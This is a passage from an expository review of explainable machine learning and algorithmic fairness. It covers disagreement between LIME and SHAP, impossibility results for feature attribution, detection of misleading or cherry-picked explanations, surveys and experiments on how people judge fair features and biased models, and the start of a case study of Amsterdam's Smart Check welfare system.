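Disagreements like this are common in practice. Krishna, Han and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists at American technology and finance companies for *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022). Twenty-two of them almost always used more than one method on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. One had seen a past bankruptcy count towards refusing a loan in one explanation and against refusing it in another.

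Krishna and colleagues then ran six methods on the same models. Two were LIME and a version of SHAP, and the other four use gradients, which measure how fast the output changes as each feature changes slightly. One dataset held seven features for each of 4,937 defendants scored by COMPAS, and another held twenty features for each of 1,000 German loan applicants. With a neural network trained on the COMPAS data, 10 of the 15 possible pairs of methods ranked the features in roughly opposite orders for some defendants. The methods disagreed more on the German data, perhaps because there were more features to rank. They also disagreed at least as much about neural networks, where reviewers need the explanations because they can't read the model, as about logistic regression.

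Agreement between the explanation methods varied. LIME and SHAP shared 95% of their top features when the features were large patches of a photograph. For the words of a news story, most pairs of methods put fewer than one in ten of the top words in the same position.

In a follow-up study, Krishna and colleagues showed researchers and engineers pairs of explanations for the COMPAS network. Participants said the two explanations mostly or completely disagreed in 68% of their answers, but this doesn't estimate how often methods disagree, because the team had picked the pairs to show a range of agreement. More worryingly, in 86% of the responses on how to settle a disagreement, participants relied on an arbitrary rule, such as a favourite method, or did not know what to do.

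Disagreement doesn't prove that any method is wrong, because a LIME weight and a Shapley value measure different things. Nearly all the data scientists knew that the numbers were not comparable, but they still expected the methods to agree on which features mattered most and in which direction, which is the information a feature review needs. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training networks so that explanation methods agree about them. Reviewers would then not have to choose between methods, but the agreement would not show that the shared answer is right.

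### Why credit can be no better than a guess

A refused applicant may want to know whether earning more would help. Suppose two models use only income, and both give an applicant on $40,000 a score of 0.6 and average 0.5 over all applicants. Shapley credits have to add up to the difference between these scores, so income gets +0.1 in both models. But the score keeps rising above $40,000 in one model, while in the other it peaks just below $40,000 and then falls. The applicant can't tell from the credit whether a raise would help or hurt.

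*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves a general version of this for methods with two properties. A method is *complete* if the credits it assigns add up to the difference between the model's output and a baseline average. It is *linear* if, whenever a model is a sum of terms, one for each feature, each feature gets the credit it would get if its term were the whole model. SHAP has both properties, and so does Integrated Gradients, which adds up gradients along a path from a baseline to the case.

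Bilodeau and colleagues prove that for any two ways a model might behave near an applicant, such as its output rising or falling with income, there are two models that behave in these ways but give income the same credit. Someone who sees only the credit cannot tell the two models apart. If a rule for reading credits is guaranteed to recognize a model whose output rises with income 80% of the time, it can be guaranteed to recognize one whose output falls at most 20% of the time. Guessing "rising" 80% of the time without looking at the credits would do as well.

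The theorem applies only when a feature has many possible values and the models are flexible enough to behave one way near the applicant and another way further away. It usually applies to neural networks. It does not apply to the scorecard, whose credits reveal its weights, and it doesn't directly cover the town, whose features have only two values. The theorem also concerns what can be guaranteed for all possible models, so the networks people actually train could be easier to explain.

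Bilodeau and colleagues therefore tested real networks. They trained ten networks on each of five tables of data, one on credit approval, and three collections of images. For 20 cases per dataset, they used the credits to predict whether raising a feature would raise the output, and whether the output was sensitive to the feature at all. They then changed the feature to check these predictions. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to random guessing in almost every experiment. LIME and simple gradients did much better on some of the tables but also often failed, and no method did better than guessing on images. *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) adds that even exact Shapley values, calculated without the shortcuts that software takes, can give credit to a feature that is irrelevant to a prediction and none to one that is relevant.

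Bilodeau and colleagues suggest asking a specific question and answering it by running the model many times. Suppose the output never changes faster than the feature does, and an auditor wants to know whether a 5% change in one feature can move the output by 1%. By their formula, five runs with randomly chosen changes will detect such an effect about 92% of the time (1 − 0.6⁵), with no false alarms. Checking ten features in combination takes roughly 20,000 runs for similar reliability, because the number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of features. That is still practical for a lender testing its own model, but not for an applicant with a refusal letter.

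Averages over many people can also mislead. A *partial dependence plot* shows how a model's average output changes as one feature changes. Hansen and Loftus (2023), in *Model-Agnostic Auditing*, simulated a hiring model in which the chance of an interview rose with age for one gender and fell with age for the other. For example, if the chance rises from 30% at age 25 to 50% at age 55 for men, and falls from 50% to 30% for women, the average for equal numbers of men and women is 40% at both ages. An auditor who sees only a flat line will conclude that age doesn't matter. Separate curves for men and women would reveal the problem, but the auditor has to think of drawing them. Hansen and Loftus also question every explanation method that works from outside the model, though they leave tests of SHAP and LIME to later work.

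### Counting the reasons for a decision

In the tests described so far, the people giving explanations were honest. Zhou and Joachims (2023), in *How to Explain and Justify Almost Any Decision*, asked how many respectable reasons an organization could find for a decision if it ignored how the decision was made. They used 6,172 records from the COMPAS data for Broward County, with 1,235 as test cases and the other 4,937 standing in for the public record against which people could check a reason.

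Zhou and Joachims counted a reason as simple if it used at most two features, taken from six facts about the defendant's record and current charge. They did not allow race, sex or age. They counted a reason as verifiable if past defendants with the same values had reoffended at a significantly higher or lower rate than defendants overall. A typical reason was that people charged with a felony who have two earlier juvenile felony convictions are significantly less likely to reoffend than defendants overall. The researchers did not correct for the number of combinations they tried, so some of the patterns will be due to chance. They left out the correction because a defendant who receives one reason cannot know how many others the organization considered.

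In 846 of the 1,235 cases (68%), there was at least one reason to call the defendant high-risk and at least one to call the same defendant low-risk, so either decision could be defended. Zhou and Joachims then checked the decisions of four systems, one of which was openly racist.

| System | How it decides | Cases with a reason for the decision |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Uses the COMPAS risk label | 91.5% |
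| Racist | Ranks defendants by race | 88.2% |
| Perfect | Knows who went on to reoffend | 91.7% |
| Random | Decides by chance | 83.2% |

The systems differ only in the 389 cases where all the available reasons support the same decision. Those reasons supported the racist system's decision in 243 of these cases and the random system's in 182. Allowing a third feature hardly changed these results.

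These figures count the available reasons. Nobody read them, so the study does not show how many defendants would have believed them. The reasons came from past records, not from LIME or SHAP, so the study does not test those methods. It does show that a reason can be short, accurate about the public record and free of protected characteristics without giving the defendant any information about how the system reached its decision. Babic and Cohen's imaginary judge, who always cites a lack of remorse, likewise has a reason to give whatever the real basis for the decision.

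Zhou and Joachims also simulated trying to catch that judge by comparing cases. In their simulation, a system gives each defendant one supporting reason where it can, and auditors see every case, decision and reason. The auditors first check whether people who received the same reason got the same decision. They always did, under all four systems, because the system gives a reason only when it supports the decision.

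A tougher check measures the share of people who got the same decision among everyone a reason fits, including those given a different reason. The average was 67% for the original system, 66% for the perfect one, 61% for the racist one and 49% for the random one. Even under the perfect system, about a third of the people a reason fitted got the opposite decision, because two facts leave out most of what matters about a person. An auditor who finds 61% therefore can't tell whether the figure reflects racist decisions or just short reasons, as there is no obvious cut-off between the two.

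The racist system stood out only when the auditors wrote their own reasons and allowed race as a feature. When each reason could use up to three features, the share for that system rose from 62% to 92%, while the share for the others rose by less than two points. A system that relied on race only a little would presumably show a smaller rise, which would be harder to interpret. The auditors needed the decisions and the case records for this test, but not the official reasons. Zhou and Joachims conclude that outsiders can check fairness better with access to decisions than with a right to explanations.

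### Detecting misleading explanations

People who provide explanations can use them to make an unfair model look fair. Several researchers have tried to work out when an auditor could detect this.

Shamsabadi, Yaghini and colleagues (2022), in *Washing The Unwashable*, study readable copies of a whole model. They prove that a copy with similar error rates for both groups understates the black box's gap in approval rates, even if the copy is made honestly. Suppose a black box approves 60% of men and 40% of women. In both groups, the copy approves 95% of the people the black box approves and 5% of those it refuses. The copy then approves 59% of men (0.95 × 60 + 0.05 × 40) and 41% of women (0.95 × 40 + 0.05 × 60), so the gap shrinks from 20 points to 18. An auditor therefore cannot treat every such difference as a sign of dishonesty.

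Their detector compares the copy's errors for men with its errors for women and raises an alarm if they differ by more than a set threshold. An unaltered copy should make similar errors for both groups, whereas one adjusted to look fairer tends to make different errors for each. The detector needs only the decisions of the black box and the copy, and each person's group. In tests on three datasets, the difference in errors grew as the copies became more misleading. In one case, halving the gap between groups that the copy showed made the difference in errors four times as large.

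A company that knows about the detector can try to stay under the threshold. For one model trained on the COMPAS data, the true gap was 21 points, but a copy that showed no gap could pass a loose threshold. When Shamsabadi and colleagues halved the threshold, the fairest-looking copy that could pass still showed a gap of about 11 points. A very strict threshold would start to flag honest copies. An auditor who has the black box's decisions and each person's group can more simply compute the true gap directly. The detector mainly adds evidence that the company's explanation is untrustworthy.

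Counterfactual explanations are harder to check, because each one can be true while the choice of which to give is misleading. *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* (Hinns, Goethals and colleagues, 2026) gives an invented case in which a lender tells a refused applicant that she would have got the loan with €10,000 more income and two more years of work. This is correct, but she would also have got it if she had been a man. The lender had said it preferred explanations that change the fewest features, and by that standard it should have given her the one about sex. Hinns and colleagues call an explanation *cherry-picked* if it is not the best available one by the provider's own true standard.

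They consider auditors with three levels of access. An auditor with the full code, the settings and the stated standard can rerun the procedure and see whether it produces the same explanations. In one example on census data, a check of ten cases found nothing wrong, while a check of 100 found eight in which a better explanation existed. Even a perfect match shows only that the stated procedure could have produced the explanations, not that the provider tried nothing else first.

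An auditor with partial access might look for explanations of suspiciously poor quality. Hinns and colleagues compared 100 pairs of runs, each pairing an ordinary search for counterfactuals with one that avoided sensitive features. In 25 of the pairs, the selective search gave explanations with fewer changes on average. Random variation between runs was often larger than the effect of the selection, so quality scores could not distinguish the two kinds of search. They also prove that detection is impossible for an auditor who has only the explanations, if there are no limits on what the model, the search method or the standard might be.

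They advise giving providers fewer choices. Regulators in fields such as banking could fix the search method and the standard in advance, and providers could commit to their random settings before seeing any results. This would make selection harder, though someone would still have to judge whether the standard was good.

*Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* goes further and argues that post-hoc methods can never certify that a model's reasoning is fair. The evidence supports this for an auditor who receives only explanations. An auditor who can run the model can establish more, for example that switching an applicant's recorded sex changes none of 10,000 decisions. This test does not show whether the model relies on proxies for sex, such as income or work history, because the switch leaves them unchanged.

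### What the explanations are still good for

Developers who want to find faults in their own model are in a much better position than outside auditors, because they have no reason to pick a flattering explanation and can test whatever it suggests. For example, a LIME explanation exposed the wolf network's reliance on snow, and a developer who sees it can confirm it by running the network on a picture of a husky in snow. If the explanation is wrong, the developer loses only a few hours.

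Explanations made after the fact are more useful for raising suspicions about a model than for clearing it. If a method gives a lot of credit to postcode, a reviewer can follow up with the within-group check. But if it gives none to race, the reviewer has learned little, since the credit may depend on the variant, the method or the person who chose it.

Researchers who want to learn about the world rather than a particular model can also use these explanations to decide what to investigate. Chen and colleagues took gene measurements from leukaemia patients and simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes. Ranking the genes by either kind of Shapley value identified more of the 40 than chance would, and the conditional variant identified the most because it spreads credit over genes that vary together. A biologist would then test the top genes in the laboratory, where a wrong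 guess would waste an experiment.

Refused applicants can benefit from a counterfactual even if the lender chose it. The applicant in the invented case got a raise, applied again two years later and received the loan. The explanation was accurate about what she could do, provided the lender kept the same model, but she could not learn from it that a man with her income and work history would have received the loan the first time.

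## Surveys and experiments with human reviewers

An accurate explanation of a model protects people only if its readers can judge whether the model's features are fair and act on what they find. Researchers have used surveys to learn which features people consider fair, and experiments to test whether people who see an explanation notice a biased model and whether their own decisions become fairer.

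### Which features people accept

*Human Perceptions of Fairness in Algorithmic Decision Making* reports a survey of 576 Americans about ten kinds of information that COMPAS uses. Respondents read that judges in Broward County were using a computer program to help decide which defendants to release before trial. For each kind of information, they saw a sample question and rated from 1 to 7 how strongly they agreed that using that information was fair. Of the respondents, 196 were workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. The other 380 came from a survey firm and roughly matched the US population.

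The table shows the Mechanical Turk workers' answers, leaving out those who were neutral. The other group ranked the features in a similar order but agreed less with one another.

| Feature | Sample question | Fair | Unfair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current charges | Is the charge a misdemeanor or a felony? | 95% | 3% |
| Own criminal history | How often have you violated parole? | 94% | 3% |
| Substance abuse | Did you use hard drugs as a juvenile? | 68% | 24% |
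| Stable work and housing | Do you have trouble paying bills? | 62% | 29% |
| Personality | Can you "sweet talk" people? | 46% | 44% |
| Criminal attitudes | May a hungry person steal? | 40% | 51% |
| Neighbourhood safety | Is there much crime near you? | 30% | 64% |
| Family's and friends' criminal history | How many friends have been arrested? | 26% | 67% |
| Social life and free time | Do you often feel left out? | 23% | 70% |
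| Education and school behaviour | What were your grades? | 21% | 71% |

Most of these respondents called the last five features unfair, although none of the five is a protected characteristic. A reviewer who removed only race, sex and age would have left all five in the model. Respondents were close to unanimous about two features but split almost evenly on personality, so a developer could not use public opinion to decide whether to include it.

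### What makes a feature seem fair

The researchers proposed that people judge a feature by eight properties:

- reliability: whether anyone can assess it reliably
- relevance: whether it matters for this decision
- privacy: whether it is private
- choice: whether a person can change it by making a decision
- causing the outcome: whether it can lead a defendant to break the terms of bail
- vicious cycle: whether using it can make the problem worse, as when people with convicted friends get longer sentences, which leaves more people with convicted friends
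- unequal results: whether using it can harm a legally protected group
- group origin: whether belonging to such a group can cause it

Reliability and relevance come from the legal rules on evidence, and choice comes from a philosophical view that people should answer for what they choose but not for bad luck. In a pilot survey, respondents cited relevance in 74% of their answers and a reason outside the list in fewer than 3%.

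In the main survey, respondents rated each feature on all eight properties as well as on fairness. The researchers trained a simple statistical model to predict the fairness verdict from the eight ratings alone. It was right for 88% of verdicts in the Mechanical Turk group and 87% in the other. A model that always guessed "not unfair" would have been right for 57% of the Mechanical Turk verdicts. Errors were concentrated among fairness ratings near the middle of the scale. The model got about a third of the 3s and 4s wrong, but only 6% of the 1s and 1% of the 7s.

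Relevance had by far the largest effect. Each extra point of relevance multiplied the odds of a person accepting the feature by 2.47, which would raise a 50% chance of acceptance to 71%. From the same 50%, an extra point for causing the outcome or for reliability would raise the chance to about 56%, and an extra point for choice would raise it to 54%. An extra point for the vicious cycle would lower it to 46%, and privacy made hardly any difference.

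The two properties that concern protected groups had no clear effect after controlling for the others. Respondents could believe that a feature harms a protected group and still accept it because it seemed relevant, so public approval of a feature is poor evidence that it is not a proxy.

### Disagreement about causes

People disagreed most about causes. The researchers measured agreement on a scale from 0 (answers spread evenly over all options) to 1 (everyone gives the same answer). For relevance, reliability and privacy, agreement was above 0.5 on at least some features. For every property that involves a cause, including choice, it was below 0.5 on all ten features, and for unequal results and group origin it was below 0.2. Kilbertus and colleagues' definitions of discrimination need a causal graph, and these answers suggest that a panel of ordinary people would struggle to agree on one.

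A single formula predicted most respondents' verdicts well, even when those verdicts were opposite. The researchers conclude that people largely share the same moral reasoning but disagree about the facts they apply it to. They hope better data on those facts could bring verdicts closer together.

There are two reasons for doubt. First, even complete records cannot always show what causes what. Second, someone who dislikes questions about a defendant's friends may call them irrelevant because of that dislike. The formula would then predict fairness judgments just as accurately, but settling the facts would change few minds. The researchers did ask a separate group about the properties without mentioning fairness, and its ratings were similar. This shows that the fairness question did not distort the other answers much, but people can dislike a feature without being asked whether it is fair.

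### Who the reviewers are

A review of the field, *Fairness Perceptions of Algorithmic Decision-Making* (2021), found only six studies of how people judge input features. In *Dimensions of Diversity in Human Perceptions of Algorithmic Fairness*, Grgić-Hlača, Weller and colleagues (2020) examined whether these judgments depend on who makes them. They asked 329 Americans to rate eight facts about defendants, again on a scale from 1 to 7.

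The average rating rose by 0.24 with each step on a five-step scale from "very liberal" to "very conservative", or about one point between the extremes. But people of all political views ranked the features in nearly the same order, with the current charge and the number of prior offences at the top and race at the bottom. A lender that set up a politically mixed panel could therefore expect its members to agree on which features are worse than others, but to disagree about which are acceptable.

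Age, sex, education and race made no clear difference to the average rating. People who had attended a bail hearing rated the use of juvenile offences 0.7 to 0.8 points lower than people who had not. Only about 48 respondents had attended a hearing, and we can't tell from the survey whether it changed their views. Even so, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues think oversight boards should include people with direct experience of the decision, who are easy to leave out because there are few of them.

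The kind of decision seems to matter less. Grgić-Hlača and colleagues report that Albach and Wright repeated the 2018 survey for six kinds of decision, including bail, loans, insurance rates and child protection, and found people's judgements mostly consistent across them.

In all these surveys, someone other than the respondents picked the features. In *I think this is fair*, Luo, Nakao and colleagues (2025) asked 26 people without AI training to think aloud while making choices usually left to experts. Using 1,000 German credit records, each participant chose which features to compare people on, which fairness measure to apply to each, and how large a gap to allow. They picked many features beyond those the law protects, used different measures for different features, and set stricter limits than experts commonly do. Some preferred to design their own measure. The study is too small to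 show how common these preferences are, but it does show that a lender's standard test may leave out comparisons its customers care about.

People's beliefs about causes also affect how they judge outcomes. In *Measuring Perceptions of Fairness in AI Systems*, Tong, Jung and colleagues (2026) asked 85 people, recruited mainly through university and data science groups, about a system that detects cancer. In one question, a model trained only on patients of race A was right 88% of the time, and one trained only on patients of race B was right 78% of the time. Participants rated three possible final systems: one with 88% accuracy for both races, one with 83% for both, and one that kept the gap. They preferred equal accuracy when the single-race models were equally accurate or they weren't given those models' accuracy, but when they saw a gap, they tended to rate the system that kept it as fairer.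 This is surprising, since 88% accuracy for both races would help one group without hurting the other. Participants seem to have taken the gap as a fact about the patients that a fair system should reflect.

### Accuracy as an excuse

People's verdicts depend mainly on whether they think a feature is relevant. In *The Impact of Features Used by Algorithms on Perceptions of Fairness*, Estornell, Zhang and colleagues (2024) found that a high accuracy figure can persuade people that it is. The researchers told 114 "selectors" that an algorithm would hire people to label photographs of dogs by breed, and asked each selector to recommend one of two algorithms drawn from a set of three.

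| Features | Accuracy, small differences | Accuracy, large differences |
|---|---|---|
| Performance at labelling | 88.4% | 73.0% |
| The same, plus eyesight and age | 91.6% | 81.9% |
| The same, plus parents' occupation and income | 94.7% | 94.7% |

In a pilot survey, 50 people rated parents' occupation and income among the least relevant facts for this job. The selectors nevertheless overwhelmingly chose the algorithm that used them, and generally judged it fairer too. The algorithms were hypothetical, and the researchers had invented the accuracy figures. Estornell and colleagues think the selectors took the higher accuracy as proof that these facts were relevant.

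Another 1,404 people believed that one of these algorithms had hired or rejected them, although the choice was random. Those who were hired did not mind which algorithm it was. Rejected workers who saw the accuracy figures preferred either of the larger algorithms to the one that used performance alone. Those who did not see the figures expressed no preference, but their behaviour differed by algorithm. Each worker could share part of a $1 bonus with the selector, and fewer rejected workers did so when they thought the algorithm had used their parents' jobs and income than when they thought it had added only eyesight and age. Rejected workers apparently wanted to understand why a feature mattered, and were less easily satisfied by the fact that it worked.

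The pattern was similar for loans. The Behavioural Insights Team reports in *Perceptions of fairness of algorithmic decision making* (2020) that people considered it unfair for a bank to use information that could be a proxy, but saw an algorithm as fairer when they thought it was more accurate. The second result is weaker because it is based on asking people what they would do if one bank were more accurate than another.

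These findings are a problem for feature review, which is meant to catch faults that accuracy tests miss. The pneumonia model's asthma rule was accurate, so a reviewer who treats accuracy as evidence of relevance would have had a reason to accept it. One simple precaution would be to have reviewers judge the features before they see how well the model performs.

### From opinions to decisions

Early experiments on explanations mostly measured opinions. In 2018, Binns and colleagues compared four styles of explanation and found that none was clearly best. Dodge and colleagues tested the same styles in *Explaining Models* in 2019. Explanations of single decisions, such as those showing what happened in similar cases, helped people see that a model treated some cases unfairly. Explanations of how each feature counts made people more confident that they understood the model and more inclined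 to call it fair. Neither experiment shows what people would do with a biased model's advice. Later studies found that what people say about a system can differ from how they use it.

*The Impact of Explanations on Fairness in Human-AI Decision-Making* (Goyal, Baumler and colleagues, 2024) measured both opinions and decisions. The researchers recruited 369 Americans online to predict whether borrowers on the lending website Prosper would repay on time, and kept 350 after excluding inattentive participants. The loans were real, but the researchers gave each borrower an invented gender, so that 60% of the men and 40% of the women had repaid on time. A model trained on these records learned to favour men. In a second version, the model and the participants saw each borrower's college instead of their gender. College acted as a proxy for gender because some were women's colleges, and the model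 learned to rate borrowers from them lower.

Each participant judged five men and five women while seeing the model's predictions. The model predicted on-time repayment for three of the men and two of the women, an approval ratio of 0.67 (women to men). Some participants also saw a bar chart of how far each feature pushed the prediction towards on-time or late repayment. The model was simple enough that the researchers could take the bars directly from its weights, so the unreliability of methods such as LIME and SHAP did not affect the results.

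After judging ten applicants, participants said how fair they thought the model was. The researchers then told everyone that it had failed the four-fifths rule. Some participants in the college version also learned which colleges were associated with women. Afterward, everyone judged ten more applicants.

The table shows the percentage-point change in the share of women whom participants approved. An asterisk marks a statistically significant change. Approvals of men did not change significantly in any of these comparisons.

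| Change | Bias through gender | Bias through college |
|---|---|---|
| Adding explanations | −13* | −7* |
| Disclosing the bias, without explanations | +6 | +3 |
| Disclosing the bias and the colleges, without explanations | not tested | +8 |
| Disclosing the bias, with explanations | +8* | +7* |
| Disclosing the bias and the colleges, with explanations | not tested | +10* |

People who could see gender in the chart rated the model much less fair than people who had no chart, by 0.89 points on average. Their approval rate for women was also 13 percentage points lower. With five women on each list, that is about two fewer approvals for every three participants. In the college version, the chart had no significant effect on how fair people thought the model was, but it still reduced women's approvals. The explanations therefore revealed the direct bias but not the proxy, and they made decisions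 less equal in both versions.

The participants' written comments suggest how this happened. Without the chart, they judged colleges by reputation, and one had never heard of Kenyon College. With the chart, some wrote that an applicant from a women's college had not gone to a good college. The chart showed only that the college lowered her score, and participants supplied the reason themselves. The same habit makes an easy story weak evidence for a feature. Others deferred to the model. After learning about the bias, one wrote that "if the AI is discriminating it probably has a good reason to".

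### What disclosure repaired

Telling people about the bias helped those who already had explanations. In the college version, disclosing both the bias and the colleges led more participants to call the model unfair, raised women's approval rate by ten points and brought it closer to men's. Accuracy fell by about one point. In the gender version, women's approval rate also rose, but the approval ratio did not improve significantly.

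Most of this improvement only undid the damage the explanations had done. Goyal and colleagues also compared people who had both explanations and disclosure with people who had neither. Those with both were better at recognizing the bias, but their decisions were no more equal.

The study's design may make the gap between noticing bias and acting on it look wider than it is. Participants could answer "neutral", which the analysis counted as agreement with the model. Many people who recognized the bias against women's colleges chose this answer, perhaps because they distrusted the prediction but had no alternative.

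Every participant also heard about the bias before the second round, so the study could not measure how much people would have changed through practice alone. Disclosing the bias and the colleges raised women's approvals by eight points without explanations and by ten with them. Only the ten-point increase was statistically significant, but it came from a larger group, so the results do not establish that disclosure works only alongside explanations.

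Another problem is that women in the invented records repaid on time less often than men, so participants who followed the model's bias were right more often, and explanations increased measured accuracy. Participants who thought their job was to predict repayment had a reason to follow the model. Many real lenders would have the same reason if a feature predicts repayment by revealing group membership.

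One result favours human reviewers. In every condition, people's decisions were more equal than the model's predictions, even without an explanation.

### Overriding a model and learning from it

Two other experiments, which Goyal and colleagues summarize, help explain why noticing unfairness is not enough. In *On Explanations, Fairness, and Appropriate Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022), Schoeffer, De-Arteaga and Kuehl studied when people overrule a model. When an explanation highlighted a protected characteristic, people thought the model less fair, and people who thought it less fair overruled it more often. But some of those overrides made the combined decisions less fair. For example, a loan officer who distrusts a model that favours men might approve one woman the model refused and refuse another it approved, which would leave the gap between men's and women's approval rates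 unchanged.

To correct a bias, a person has to know which decisions it affected and in which direction. A bar for gender on a chart explaining one woman's refusal gives some of that information. It does not show whether the model would have approved her if she were a man, or how many other women it refused because of their gender.

Wang, Liang and Yin (2023) used bids for rental housing to study how a biased model affects the people it advises. Explanations led participants to make less fair decisions. The effect continued after the researchers removed the model's predictions and explanations, apparently because participants had learned the bias. If this happens at work, loan officers may repeat a model's bias even after their lender withdraws the model.

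### A model that failed every black man

The participants in Goyal's experiment saw the feature that mattered, or a proxy for it. *"Trust Junk" Leads to Unjustified Support for Highly Discriminatory Predictive Models* (Correll, Havens and Nourani, 2026) tested accurate explanations that left out that feature. "Trust junk", a term from earlier work, is material that makes people trust a model without giving them any real insight into it.

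One study used the records of about 20,000 people who took the US bar exam in the 1990s. Its model's only rule was to predict that black men would fail and everybody else would pass. The model was 93.7% accurate, which is worse than the 94.8% accuracy of predicting that all candidates pass.

The researchers divided 83 participants into three groups and asked each participant to judge eight candidates. The first group saw each candidate's profile, the model's prediction, and a note about the university computer scientists who had built the model. The second group also saw statistics on the model's accuracy. The third saw all of this, plus charts comparing the candidate with others and short profiles of three similar candidates. These short profiles gave the candidates' real exam results instead of the model's predictions. Most black men had passed the exam, so the real results helped to conceal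 that the model predicted every black man would fail.

Participants with all the extra material agreed with the model on 82.6% of candidates, compared with 69.5% in the other two groups. When the model was wrong, they followed it 89% of the time, compared with 75% for the others. They also reported trusting the model more than participants with only the basic information did.

Opinions about fairness changed less clearly. The groups did not differ significantly on whether the model was ethical, biased by gender or biased overall. People with the basic information rated the model's fairness on race 3.9 out of 7, and people in the other two groups rated it 4.8. In their written answers, 12 of the 28 people with the least information raised a problem with race or gender, more than in either of the other groups. Three of the 83 participants partly worked out what drove the predictions, for example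 by naming race alongside family income, and nobody worked it out fully.

Nobody in the experiment saw the rule, or any figure for how much race and gender counted, so the result doesn't show that people cannot recognize a racist rule. A reviewer who could read the one-line rule would have needed no statistics, which supports Rudin's case for readable models. A simple outcome test would also have exposed the model, since it passed no black men. The experiment is evidence against the assumption that more information makes a review better. A firm could fill a long report with true statements of this kind, and each page might make readers slightly more willing to approve the model.

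### Showing the bias instead of the features

If people have trouble inferring bias from features, a display could show the bias directly. Daish, Dix and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making*, tried this with parole decisions. In their chart, a vertical line showed the size and direction of the model's overall ethnic bias, and bars showed each feature's contribution to it. Participants could point at a bar to see the practical effect of that feature's bias.

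The 48 participants were Americans without special training: twelve each of black men, black women, white men and white women. Each decided cases alone, with a model's recommendation, and with both a recommendation and the bias chart, in varying order. The cases came from COMPAS records, which the researchers had rebalanced so that black and white candidates, and men and women, had the same criminal histories and rates of reoffending. Any difference in how a participant treated the groups would therefore come from the participant or the display.

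For each person, the researchers measured gaps between groups and averaged their sizes, whichever group was ahead. All the figures are percentage points.

| Gap | Alone | With recommendation | With recommendation and bias chart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, by race | 26.6 | 16.7 | 11.1 |
| Accuracy, by sex | 24.5 | 17.2 | 11.0 |
| Share refused parole, by race | 27.1 | 18.8 | 14.4 |
| Share refused parole, by sex | 22.9 | 18.8 | 11.7 |

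Overall accuracy stayed at about 60%. Daish and colleagues conclude that the bias chart made people's decisions significantly fairer than when they decided alone, but describe the gain over plain recommendations as marginal.

The gaps may have shrunk simply because participants decided more cases with help than without it. They decided 8 cases alone, 16 with recommendations and 32 with the chart. The first 8 included only four black and four white candidates, so one more correct answer for one race than for the other made a gap of 25 points. With sixteen candidates of each race, the same difference makes a gap of only about six points.

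Chance alone would therefore produce smaller gaps in the longer conditions. For an unbiased reviewer who is right 60% of the time about everyone, the expected gap in accuracy is about 27 points with 8 cases, 19 with 16 and 14 with 32. Daish and colleagues report gaps by race of 27, 17 and 11 points. They say that a simulation before the study found no significant effect from the different numbers of cases. But by this arithmetic, chance would account for most of the improvement in accuracy gaps, leaving little for the chart to explain. The same problem affects the other gaps.

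Another reported benefit has a similar weakness. The average share of parole refusals that were correct rose from 45% when people decided alone to 63% with the chart. But half of the candidates had reoffended and about 60% of participants' decisions were correct, so more than half of all refusals combined must have been correct even without help. The researchers probably got 45% by averaging percentages they had calculated for each person from a handful of refusals.

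The researchers also simulated the bias displays, using random numbers, and balanced the model's recommendations so that half were right for every group. Even when the chart showed a strong bias against black candidates, the advice beside it had none. The experiment could therefore test whether a warning about bias makes people more even-handed, but not whether they correct a biased model. Participants correctly identified the amount of bias on the chart 65% of the time and its direction 60% of the time. They also found the system harder to use with the chart than without it.

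The idea deserves a better test because in Goyal's experiment, where the model really was biased, participants who already had explanations approved more women after they learned of the bias. A fair comparison would give every condition the same number of cases and use a model whose bias matches what the display shows.

### Reviewing a model and deciding a case

In all of these experiments on decisions, people judged individual cases with a model's help, as a loan officer or a judge would. A developer or outside auditor who carries out a feature review instead decides whether anyone should use the model at all.

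The gap between noticing bias and correcting it matters much more for the loan officer than for the auditor. A loan officer who sees that a model marks down women still has to decide which women it has wrongly refused, and the participants in Goyal's experiment did this badly. An auditor who sees the same chart can send the model back. Explanations help auditors by making direct bias easier to notice, so for them the serious failure is that people did not notice the proxy. The auditor's remedy is also better, because a change to the model affects every applicant, while a loan officer's correction affects one.

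An auditor could also have more data than these participants. Participants in Goyal's experiment saw ten applicants before the disclosure and no figures for men and women as groups. With a few thousand decisions and a record of gender, an auditor could compute the approval ratio and check which colleges accounted for the gap. The experiment came closest to providing this information when it told participants about the bias and the colleges, which is when those in the college version recognized the problem.

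Professional reviewers might also do worse in some respects. They would probably know more about lending, so they could think of more reasons why a college or an address should matter. They may want to please the firm that pays them, or may have already approved many similar models. The experiments with lay people don't show which of these influences would be stronger.

None of these studies tested trained auditors who had several days, the whole model and data on protected groups. None had a team approve or reject a model, or compared a readable model with a black box and its post-hoc explanation on that task. They also did not test precautions a careful reviewer might take, such as predicting a feature's direction before seeing it or running the within-group check.

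Such an experiment would need sound models as well as biased ones. Everyone in Goyal's and Correll's experiments worked with a biased model, so a participant who called every model unfair would have seemed good at detecting bias. If auditors reviewed twenty models, ten with a planted fault and ten without, researchers could count both the faults the auditors caught and the sound models they rejected. The researchers could also vary the faults, planting an obvious use of gender, a proxy like the women's colleges, and an error like the asthma rule that only someone who knows the field would recognize.

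## Systems in use and legal duties to explain

Outsiders have tried to review models used by cities, lenders, courts and employers. These cases show what can happen in a review but not how often, and the ones that become public are unusual. *A detailed explainer on what we did and how we did it*, by Lighthouse Reports, describes how journalists spent two years asking governments across Europe for the models they use to detect welfare fraud. Of the dozens of cities the journalists contacted, only Rotterdam gave them both the finished model and the code behind it.

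### Amsterdam's readable model

Amsterdam began designing its own model, Smart Check, in 2019, and wanted to avoid the mistakes of earlier Dutch systems. In the best-known scandal, the authorities wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents of childcare benefit fraud, and the government resigned in 2021. Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), a joint investigation by MIT Technology Review, Lighthouse Reports and the newspaper Trouw, follows Smart Check from its design to its end.

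Smart Check was designed to select welfare applications for investigation, which caseworkers had done until then. Investigators can demand bank records and visit people's homes, and more than half of their investigations of applications find no wrongdoing. The city hoped to investigate fewer people and find errors in a larger share of those investigations.

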